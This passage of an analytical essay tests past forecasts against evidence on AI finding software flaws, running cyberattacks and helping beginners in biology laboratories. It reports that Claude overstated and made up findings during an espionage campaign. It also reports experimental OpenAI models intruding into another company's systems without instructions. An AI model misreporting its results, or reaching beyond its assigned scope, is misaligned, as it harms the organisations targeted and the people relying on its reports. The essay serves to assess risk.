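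All these figures come from Anthropic, which makes the model, and outsiders could check only a few of the findings in April because developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them. Anthropic published coded fingerprints of some unpatched findings so it could later prove it had them. It also hired security professionals to review 198 of the model's reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. This supports the claim that the model judges severity well, but Anthropic sends reviewers the findings that look most severe first, so the 198 may not represent the thousands not yet reviewed.

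Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for this ability, which followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. The 2025 contest offers a smaller sign that general coding ability carries over to security work. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of repairing the contest's 63 planted flaws, using the same LLM for both. A general coding agent produced valid patches for 33 flaws, and a program specialised in security did so for 31.

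Schneier's views changed with the evidence. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, he published *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, an essay he had written beforehand. In it, he observed that AI's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities had "increased dramatically over the past few months". He was still unsure whether AI would find the more subtle and obscure ones.

### Human teams, ten years after Mayhem

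Machines have also done much better against people since Mayhem came last. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, 2026) describes a contest in which AI agents that chose their own steps and tools outperformed most human teams and came second overall.

The best people were still ahead of AI in at least one larger event, the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, run by the training company Hack The Box. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 finishers included AI agents. Haris Pylarinos, Hack The Box's chief executive, concluded that AI was working alongside the strongest practitioners, not replacing them. His company has a reason to stress this because it trains people in these skills, but the ranking supports his conclusion.

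How well an AI system performs depends heavily on the difficulty of the contest. Bengio and colleagues mention one that placed in the top 3% of a 2025 competition for high-school students and then failed to solve any problems in a professional one. Such contests also include many kinds of puzzles, so their results measure flaw-finding only roughly.

### Which premise failed

Rapid7 based its case on the premises that finding the harder flaws takes some understanding of what code means, and that existing machine-learning methods, including transformers, could not provide it.

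The first premise was only partly true of flaws in general, as fuzzing had shown for years. But Rapid7 knew this and was writing about the flaws that fuzzers miss, and for those the premise looks right. In FFmpeg, for example, automated tests ran the faulty line five million times without revealing the flaw. Finding it required working out how that line related to the rest of the program.

The premise about transformers was wrong. Within five years, transformer models were finding exactly this kind of flaw in some of the most heavily tested software in the world. Rapid7 was correct that such a model is, mathematically, a function fitted to examples, but wrong to infer that a fitted function could not track the meaning of code across several files. Philosophers can still dispute whether Mythos Preview understands anything, but the answer matters little to a company whose software it has broken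 into.

The claim that writing code and finding bugs are entirely different problems also failed. The models appear to have become good at finding flaws in code by learning to write and reason about it. This also answers tfb's point about data. The models learned mostly from ordinary text and code, so nobody had to collect billions of labelled bugs, much as persuasive models had needed no large archive of debates.

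The comparison with SAT was weak from the start. NP-completeness concerns the difficulty of solving every case, including the worst, but an attacker needs only one usable flaw and can skip programs that are too hard to analyse. If the comparison ruled out machines, it would also rule out human experts, who have no known fast method for solving SAT either.

In Rapid7's defense, the transformers did not work alone. The 2025 systems combined LLMs with conventional tools, and Mythos Preview could run programs to check for suspected flaws instead of only reading the code. This matters because a model that can test its guesses needs less insight than one that has to be right the first time. But Rapid7 had called for new ways of representing code and new learning algorithms, and the progress came mainly from larger and better-trained models of a kind it had expected to be inadequate, working with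 existing tools.

The stronger claim, that the difficult flaws would need "genuine AI", is harder to judge. Mythos Preview is a broad system, and anyone willing to call it genuine AI can say the prediction came true. The 2025 contest is better evidence against the claim. The LLMs of that year were well short of human breadth, yet systems built around them found most of the planted flaws that the fuzzer missed. Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, so this result does not settle whether the hardest flaws need genuine AI.

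### Patching and the people who do it

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. In his 2026 essay, Schneier doubted that AI would patch flaws as easily as it finds them, because patching often takes "more holistic testing and understanding". He thus applied to patching the same requirement that Rapid7 had applied to finding flaws.

Some evidence supports this. In 2025 the finalists patched fewer flaws than they found. Zhang and colleagues had two people check every patch in their comparison by hand, because a patch can pass all the automatic tests and still be wrong. However, the gap between flaws found and flaws patched in the contest was not large, and one team lost most of its patching points because of a fault in its submission software.

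Good bug reports help the people who maintain software, but they also create work for them. Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real. Cybersecurity Dive reported that after the 2025 contest, DARPA offered $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems to find and fix flaws in important software, and that it tracked how they worked with the maintainers.

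But even accurate reports take time to deal with. Anthropic checks its findings by hand before passing them on, partly to avoid flooding maintainers, and this is one reason so few of the flaws had been patched by April. Keith Levkoff, who works for a maker of home-theatre equipment, commented under Schneier's 2024 post that finding a bug is often much cheaper than fixing it, testing the fix and checking that nothing else has broken. He argued that attackers would gain more than manufacturers if both received the same list of flaws at the same time. A commenter on the 2026 essay, posting as otto, described an organisation already "crushed by thousands of outstanding vulns".

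Carlini and colleagues accept that attackers could have the advantage for a time but expect defenders to benefit more in the end, as they did from fuzzing. Schneier made much the same forecast in 2019. The flood of newly discovered flaws he warned about has come, though in the cases reported here the finders were on the defenders' side. His bet that vulnerabilities will eventually disappear can't be judged for a few more years.

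## Running a cyberattack from start to finish

A software flaw may let an intruder into one computer, but the intruder usually wants something on another. Reaching it takes a series of steps through an unfamiliar network, and what the intruder learns at each step can change the next. Many people who accepted that machines could find flaws still doubted that a machine could carry out a whole intrusion without a person in charge.

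### Six stages

CSET's 2020 report *Automating Cyber Attacks* divides an attack into six stages: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, command and control, pivoting, and actions on objective. Pivoting means using one compromised computer to reach others, and the final stage is carrying out the attacker's goal, such as stealing files. Researchers at the defence company Lockheed Martin set out the original version of this model, known as the kill chain, in 2010. The model makes attacks look too linear, as CSET concedes, but it helps to explain why a whole attack is harder than any part of it. The attacker may have to get through all six stages, and the defenders have a chance to stop the attack at each one.

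Some programs had run whole attacks since the 1980s. The Morris worm, which copied itself from machine to machine, disabled more than 2,000 computers in 15 hours with nobody directing it. Its author could not control it, and it did far more damage than he apparently intended. A worm can attack whatever it meets, but an intruder who wants particular files from a particular organisation has to make choices that nobody can write down in advance.

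CSET's example is the theft of plans for the C-17, an American military cargo plane. Chinese hackers had broken into networks but could not tell which files mattered. They sent lists of thousands of files to an aviation expert in Canada, who marked the ones worth copying.

Pivoting seemed to need the same sort of judgement. CSET wrote that, as of 2020, only a person at the keyboard could improvise in this way. It did not expect this to last indefinitely, and thought it imprudent to rule out a machine that could help with such work within a few years. It thought such a machine would most likely come from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind the programs that mastered Go. It discussed language models mainly as tools for writing phishing messages. LLMs ended up doing this work, though developers now use reinforcement learning to train them too.

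Long attacks exposed weaknesses in LLMs. According to a report covered in TechInformed, researchers had seen AI agents issue irrelevant commands, lose track of an operation's progress, and fail to recover from simple errors without human help. Such mistakes matter more in a long attack than in a single task, because each step builds on the ones before it.

### The doubts of 2024 and 2025

In January 2024 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a two-year forecast, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. The agency was almost certain that AI would increase the number and impact of attacks, and it expected AI to help most with phishing. It expected AI to give skilled attackers minimal help with moving through a network, and novices none. This work, along with finding flaws and writing code to exploit them, would "continue to rely on human expertise" in the near term.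 The agency thought more advanced uses of AI were unlikely before 2025.

The forecast assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", for which the NCSC gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an example. The NCSC wrote that a breakthrough could change the threat and that it would keep the assumption under review. It did not say that automated attacks would have to wait for AGI, though a reader could infer this from the assumption.

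Three months later the dispute was about a narrower question, whether LLM agents could exploit flaws that were already public. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, reported that agents could do this by themselves in real systems. Chris Rohlf, who had commented on a draft of CSET's report, rejected their conclusions in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). He described their collection of 15 examples as small and made up mostly of flaws in web software. He had already answered an earlier paper by the same team in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024). There he accepted that automation could lower costs for attackers and defenders, but asked for careful analysis of any claim that AI had achieved this. Despite their sweeping titles, both posts reviewed what particular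 experiments had shown about the agents of early 2024. Rohlf made no forecasts in them and did not discuss whole intrusions.

In July 2025 the security company Forescout published the results of more than 50 simulations, which Harme (2025) summarises in *AI-driven cyberattacks remain rare as models show key flaws*. The models were given two tasks in finding flaws and two in writing code to exploit them. The share of models that failed was 48% on the first flaw-finding task and 93% on the second exploit-writing task. No model completed every phase, and Harme infers that AI could not yet carry out a complete attack on its own.

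This inference goes beyond Forescout's simulations, which covered parts of an early stage of an attack and did not measure whether a model could move through a network. A model that cannot write a new exploit may still be able to run an attack, because intruders can often use existing tools.

Later that year, the news site Transformer reported several doubts in *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* (2025), whose full title adds "for now at least". Juraj Jánošík, head of AI at the security company ESET, said a model able to act without a person giving it a purpose was still far off. The article also quotes Schneier, who asked whether anyone could simply tell an AI to break into a network. He said early results were "not zero, but they're not great", and expected them to improve.

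John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI argued that such attacks involve very diverse tasks and much independent action in unfamiliar surroundings. The article quotes him as saying of the most secure systems, which defeat even the best human hackers, that "getting to that world is very close to AGI". This is close to the strongest kind of requirement claim, but it applies only to the hardest targets. The other doubters said that AI could not yet carry out such attacks, or would not do so soon, but none of them said it would need general intelligence.

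### Kevin Mandia's prediction

In May 2025, Axios' *Mandiant founder warns of AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, expected an attack by AI agents within a year. Mandia thought that criminals would attempt one before governments did, and that the first would be "a bit sloppy". He expected the criminals to use a less controlled model, because the well-known companies' models were good at refusing. He thought the victims might never learn that AI was involved.

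Chester Wisniewski of the security company Sophos replied that criminals might already have the ability but little reason to use it. Ordinary theft was still easy, he said, and criminals were "really lazy". On this view, the absence of AI-run attacks reflected criminals' incentives as much as the limits of the technology.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that used its model Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published in November, attributes it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. China's foreign ministry responded that the country does not support hacking. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful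 intrusions.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as when to go from reconnaissance to a break-in and which data to take. Once it had approval, Claude moved through networks, which CSET had thought needed a human at the keyboard. It also sorted stolen material by its intelligence value, a job the C-17 thieves had hired an expert to do. Anthropic gives no measure of how well Claude sorted the material.

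Anthropic based the estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, so it measures the amount of activity, not its importance. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, then an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. The attack could still have depended on the operator's judgement in those few minutes.

Claude also frequently overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check every result, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

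Mandia was right about the date, since the operation came to light about five months after his prediction. The rest of the prediction fits less well, because the attackers worked for a state, according to Anthropic, and they used a leading company's model, which is how the company noticed them. But Anthropic had also reported in August that criminals were using Claude for large-scale theft and extortion, though people directed that work much more closely. If that counts as an attack by AI agents, Mandia was right about the criminals too.

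The campaign also fell within the two years covered by the NCSC's first forecast. The NCSC had expected AI to give attackers little help in moving through a network, which now looks like an underestimate for at least one group. It correctly predicted that attackers who already had skill and money would benefit first.

### The objection about people and tools

Many security experts thought Anthropic had made too much of the campaign. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reported doubts about how autonomous the operation had been. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get results from these models "that nobody else can". Tim Mitchell, a researcher at Sophos, said the attackers had apparently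 taken existing tools and had an AI agent run them instead of a person.

Anthropic's own account supports much of this. The group relied overwhelmingly on freely available tools and had built software to coordinate many copies of Claude, so people had done a lot of work before the attacks began. Tentler's suspicion is harder to assess because only Anthropic had the full records. The model errors described in the report suggest that these users found it frustrating too.

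The objection counts against any claim that AI planned the campaign alone or invented a new form of attack. It gives much less support to the idea that a person has to be at the keyboard. Spies have used ready-made tools for decades, and the hard part was deciding which to use next and interpreting the results. According to the Sophos researcher, the AI took over that part. Even when a human chooses the target, most of the attack is still left to do, just as it would be if the same officials had hired a team of hackers.

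The small number of successes is a better reason for caution. The group entered only a handful of 30 organisations, and nobody knows how many it would have entered without Claude. Claude may mostly have saved the group labour. The researcher at Sophos thought the only change for defenders was that they would have much less time to notice an attack. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, made a similar point in Axios' *The Big One* (2026), describing AI as "scaling existing weaknesses" in software and systems.

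### Tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has better evidence on what a model can do alone. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures tasks by how long they would take a human expert. With a fixed computing allowance, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete tasks of about 16 minutes four times out of five. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete this reliably was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months.

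Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found thousands of serious flaws in April 2026, did much better than either trend. It completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so AISI could not tell where its limit lay. AISI estimates that each of those tasks would take an expert at least eight hours. Some of AISI's task durations are experts' guesses. The tasks are also separate exercises, so they do not show that a model can carry out a whole attack.

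AISI tests whether models can run a cyberattack from start to finish on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. Its first two ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, were small and undefended, and the model started with access to the network. A third range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI built it with a security firm, and the NCSC helped review its design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, nobody deliberately left a way in for the models to find.

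| Range | Defences | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | None | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | None | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | None | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened, automated protection | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | Hardened, automated protection | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
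| Zero Energy | Hardened, automated protection | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The count of 12 comes from *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The five-hour run was faster than usual. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and a cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both are general-purpose models. AISI gave them only an objective, and they formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

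This is close to what Schneier asked about in 2025, and the results are no longer poor. But the models had several advantages. AISI had disabled their safeguards and, for technical reasons, switched off one of the network's protections. No security staff were watching for intruders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had planned. Unlike most organisations' networks, this one was also small and had no real users or cloud services. However, AISI thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results.

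The Zero Energy result does not settle Halstead's claim. The range was a hard target by the standards of an ordinary company, but Halstead meant systems that keep out the best human hackers, and nobody has shown that the range was that secure. A reader who considers GPT-6.2 Astra close to AGI could also accept both the claim and the result.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that a leading model carried out every stage of an attack on a real network. Booz Allen is a defence contractor and urges the US government to speed up its work on AI for cyber offence and defence, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. But the report's conclusion agrees with AISI's later result.

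### Did OpenAI's models act alone?

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models taking a security test reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face, without instructions to do so. Booz Allen counts this as a model completing a whole attack by itself in the real world. Christopher Whyte, who studies cybersecurity at Virginia Commonwealth University, told VCU News that this was only partly true. People had supplied the objective, the tools and the computing power, and had deliberately reduced the safeguards. In that sense, he said, the models were only finding an unexpected way to meet the goal they were given, as AI systems have done for years. But they worked out for themselves that Hugging Face's information would help, and nobody specified the steps in between.

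The two sides differ mainly over what "alone" means. The models acted alone in the sense that no person directed the intrusion, though they did not set their own goal. The first sense is the one that matters for the doubts of 2020 to 2025. Whyte stressed that a system can cause serious security problems without malicious intentions. A few months earlier, Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, had told Axios that a state that lost control of an AI agent could accidentally cause food or water supplies to fail.

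### Official reports of attacks in 2026

For most of 2026, the official record contained no criminal or state attack that AI had run from start to finish. *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in April Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, said fully agentic attacks on a mass scale were not yet common. In September, Google's position was that attackers were building agents that could manage parts of an operation under human direction, but that it had still not observed a fully autonomous attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*.

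Two months later, on 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack run by AI from start to finish. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, explains that no human took part in any stage of the intrusion. The targets included French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google attributed the attack to Russian speakers based on comments in the code, but did not name a group or a state.

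People had still built the system and set it running. It used several language models together, including some of the most advanced. It left plenty of traces for investigators, so the attackers had given up stealth for speed. This made it less patient and stealthy than the 2025 campaign, and in some ways more like a computer worm that can reason.

Google's other figures are harder to interpret. It counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI may explain part of the increase, but the count does not separate flaws that AI found from those that people found. After one pair of security fixes in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them.

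In the same month, Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks that used AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure, as The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports. These cases are strong evidence that agents now take part in harmful intrusions, but weaker evidence that they act autonomously, because an attacker may still direct an agent closely.

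Google's report is the most direct test of a forecast the NCSC made in May 2025. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the agency judged that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely by 2027 and that skilled attackers would have to remain in the loop. It used "unlikely" for a set range of probabilities, so the forecast did not rule out such an attack, and it also warned that technical surprise was likely. Whether the forecast failed depends on the meaning of "advanced", which the NCSC did not define. A noisy campaign that included school and entertainment websites may not qualify, and Zero Energy was a test with no human defenders. But the agency's judgement about skilled attackers has held up poorly, since nobody was in the loop during the intrusion Google reported. After AISI published its results in December 2026, the NCSC told organisations to reassess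 their resilience.

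## Biology: laboratory advice and laboratory work

A cyberattack happens inside computers, so an AI agent can carry out every step. In a biology laboratory, an LLM can explain a procedure and suggest why it failed, but a person still has to measure the liquids, look at the cells and notice when something is wrong. Long before LLMs existed, scholars of biological weapons argued that this work depends on skills that people can't learn from written instructions. If they are right, even excellent advice should not help a beginner much.

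Researchers have since checked expert forecasts in this field against results twice. In the first case, most experts surveyed thought LLMs would not match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems until after 2030, but a model did so within months. In the second, most forecasters expected LLMs to help many beginners complete a set of laboratory tasks, but hardly any of the beginners finished.

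### Skill that nobody writes down

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes developing biological weapons as difficult, slow and expensive, with results that rarely match the investment. She is a biodefence scholar at George Mason University and interviewed former scientists, technicians and managers from the American and Soviet weapons programmes. In a later podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she traces the programmes' difficulties to tacit knowledge, which people build through practice and cannot easily put into words. For example, biologists can see that their cells are doing well but struggle to explain what they are looking at. They may not even realise that an experiment works because of a particular way they do something.

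Leading specialists at one new Soviet facility needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with training from experienced colleagues. Veterans of the American programme told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they had needed about two decades. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes a Soviet production site that took five years to produce a weapon, even though the institute that had designed it supplied extensive written procedures and samples. The site's staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work beside them, and they also had to adapt the procedures to local conditions by trial and error.

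A summary of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's views, published in January by George Mason University (2024), extends the argument to AI, which "does not overcome this barrier" because new tools require new expertise. In her article, she argues that users who lack basic knowledge cannot tell whether AI's advice is right, and that even faultless instructions do not give them hands-on skill. She accepts that AI may help experts diagnose problems, though they would still have to do the experiments. She adds that turning a laboratory sample into a weapon takes a range of skills no single person has.

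This claim is of middle strength because the requirement is unwritten skill, with no mention of general intelligence. Unlike the claims about chess or software flaws, it gives no reason to think a more intelligent machine would succeed. Taken strictly, it applies to any adviser who can only send messages, including the best virologist. Kapor's argument about human experience was similar, but the human candidates in a Turing test can also send only words. In a laboratory, the result depends on what people do with their hands, so unwritten skill could matter far more.

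How much tacit knowledge matters depends on the kind. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the term covers very different things. Some tacit knowledge is expert judgement that people could write down but usually don't, some is muscle memory, and some exists only in teams that work together. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or in weeks without it. Diagnosing a failure that no manual covers takes years of experience, but they argue that someone may not need some of this expertise to cause harm.

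In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that LLMs can describe what a biological weapons project needs to succeed. They conclude that models from 2024 could already guide a motivated person. Their evidence about AI comes from conversations with three models, so it is evidence of the advice's quality, not of what a beginner could do with it. Writers at the University of Cambridge doubt that a chatbot's instructions would be enough to produce a usable weapon, but ask whether AI-assisted training and laboratory automation could gradually make producing one easier.

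### The Virology Capabilities Test

In April 2025 the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark that covers know-how experts can put into words. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), it has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical problems in laboratory work, many with images. The organisations developed it with 57 virologists, who based many of the questions on difficulties in their own experiments. They designed the questions to be hard to answer with a web search.

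Virologists then answered questions in their own specialities that they had not written or reviewed. With internet access, they got 22.1% right on average. OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose LLM, scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts on the questions each had been given. Among older models, GPT-4o did better than 53% of the experts and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better than 67%.

The questions were deliberately obscure, so the experts' low average does not mean that virologists are usually wrong about their own work. Although o3 scored higher, it still got more than half the questions wrong, so its score does not show that its advice was reliable.

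The test also leaves out noticing that an experiment has failed and deciding which details are relevant. Somebody has already done both by the time a virologist turns the failure into an exam question, but a beginner would have to do them before asking an LLM for help. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which used only the text questions to test a newer model, says these questions measure "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

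The article in AI Frontiers made the much bolder argument that public LLMs with a virologist's skills increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude", because hundreds of millions of people can use them. It acknowledged that no freely available LLM could create a dangerous virus by itself for an unskilled user. But its estimate assumes that people who use an LLM gain the skill it shows on tests, which nobody had yet shown in a laboratory.

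### Experts who expected it after 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records in prediction tournaments. Among the experts, 78% had doctorates and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research.

The survey's median respondent thought that no LLM would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then made the comparison and found that o3 matched the top team as of April 2025, more than five years earlier than forecast. The institute thinks that LLMs have probably also met the survey's standard for long written answers about biological threats, years before most respondents expected.

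Respondents also estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% on the assumption that LLMs could match the top team in early 2026. Several other hypothetical abilities raised it by a similar amount.

o3 went on to meet the condition, but that doesn't necessarily mean the experts' real estimate was 1.5%. Someone who thinks an ability is years away may assume that any model with that ability must be far more advanced in other ways too. On learning that an existing model has it, they might decide that the test was a poorer sign of danger than they had thought.

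A later survey is weak evidence of this. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that 77 people surveyed after the o3 result was public also gave a median of 0.3% for a similar event in 2028. The comparison is rough because this group had different members and its question also covered outbreaks that did at least $1 trillion in damage.

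In the first survey, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to get around their restrictions and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. So even people who expected AI to add considerably to the danger thought that ordinary policy could remove most of the increase.

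### 153 beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether LLMs help beginners with laboratory work. The few earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten or fewer participants. For this one, the research nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.

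An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI tools. From June to August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The LLM group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with their safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had received four hours of training in using LLMs.

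The trial had five tasks. Three of them, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, formed its core because they represent the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants were told the goal of each task but not how to reach it, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

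Only four people in the LLM group and five in the internet group completed all three core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | With LLMs | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
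| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The LLM group did better on four of the five tasks, but chance could explain each of these differences. The strongest evidence of a benefit came from growing cells. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 63% of the internet group, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The LLM group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Across the four tasks that followed the liquid-handling exercise, more people in the LLM group reached each of 22 intermediate steps, except the last step of assembling DNA.

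Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that LLMs multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a lower chance of success with LLMs) to 2.62.

The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. If LLMs had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The same few people also tended to succeed at several tasks. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, only 2% to 3% of each group would have managed both, but at least 5% of one group and 7% of the other did. This suggests that differences between people mattered a great deal, with or without AI.

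Even success in this trial would not have shown that a beginner could make a weapon, because Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and tested the steps separately rather than as a whole project.

### Forecasts of the trial

Before anyone knew the results, Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete the core tasks. They surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

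| Median forecast | With LLMs | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. If the overall median had been right, about 21 people in the LLM group would have finished, but only four did. Hong and colleagues had been even more optimistic when they planned the trial, assuming success rates of about 40% with LLMs and 19% without.

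The virologists, who knew the work best, made the largest errors. They expected 30% of beginners to succeed with only the internet. Their median forecasts imply that LLMs would make success only a third more likely, while the superforecasters' medians imply that LLMs would double the chance of success, so the virologists' errors weren't mainly due to overestimating AI. With only 17 virologists, these comparisons are uncertain, but they suggest that the virologists had forgotten how hard the basics are for a beginner.

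Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had seen something similar in her interviews. A former Soviet weapons scientist first told her that terrorists could easily make one kind of biological weapon. When she asked the scientist to go through each stage, the scientist kept adding things the terrorists would have to know, and eventually decided that it was not so simple. Former American weapons scientists reacted in the same way. If people do not realise they have tacit knowledge, experts will tend to underestimate how much of it a beginner lacks.

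Learning the results changed the forecasters' risk estimates only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. But when Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the LLM group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, the median estimate rose to 0.7%.

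### Why both results can be right

On the Virology Capabilities Test, a model answers questions that experts have already written. In the trial, beginners had to notice a problem, describe it, judge the answer and carry it out, and repeat this for weeks. A model can be very good at answering the test questions while people who use it fail at the laboratory work. The two surveys asked about these different things, so respondents could underestimate the models on the test and overestimate their usefulness in the trial without contradiction.

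Hong and colleagues suggest that a beginner may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer, the weakness that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley pointed out. The participants' opinions fit this explanation. Between the second and eighth weeks, the LLM group came to think less of the help they were getting, while the internet group became more convinced that LLMs would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

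Participants may also have used the models badly. In comments published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's researchers points out that such trials measure people's ability to use a model as well as the model's own ability. For example, 40% of the LLM group never uploaded a picture, although pictures might have helped with troubleshooting. The trial might therefore underestimate what people could do with more practice. However, participants who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so more use of the same kind might not have helped.

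Another randomised study gave beginners eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer instead of in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the study, says that the beginners with LLMs also beat experts on several of the benchmarks. Nearly 90% said that the models' safeguards had not seriously hindered them. The beginners still did worse than the models did alone, so they did not make full use of the models' ability.

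*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls these two trials the most rigorous experimental attempts so far to study the risk. Comparing them suggests that LLMs help much more with work on a screen than at a bench. But the trials used different tasks and different measures of success, and some of the work in the laboratory trial was also done on a screen.

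### When the models gave wrong advice

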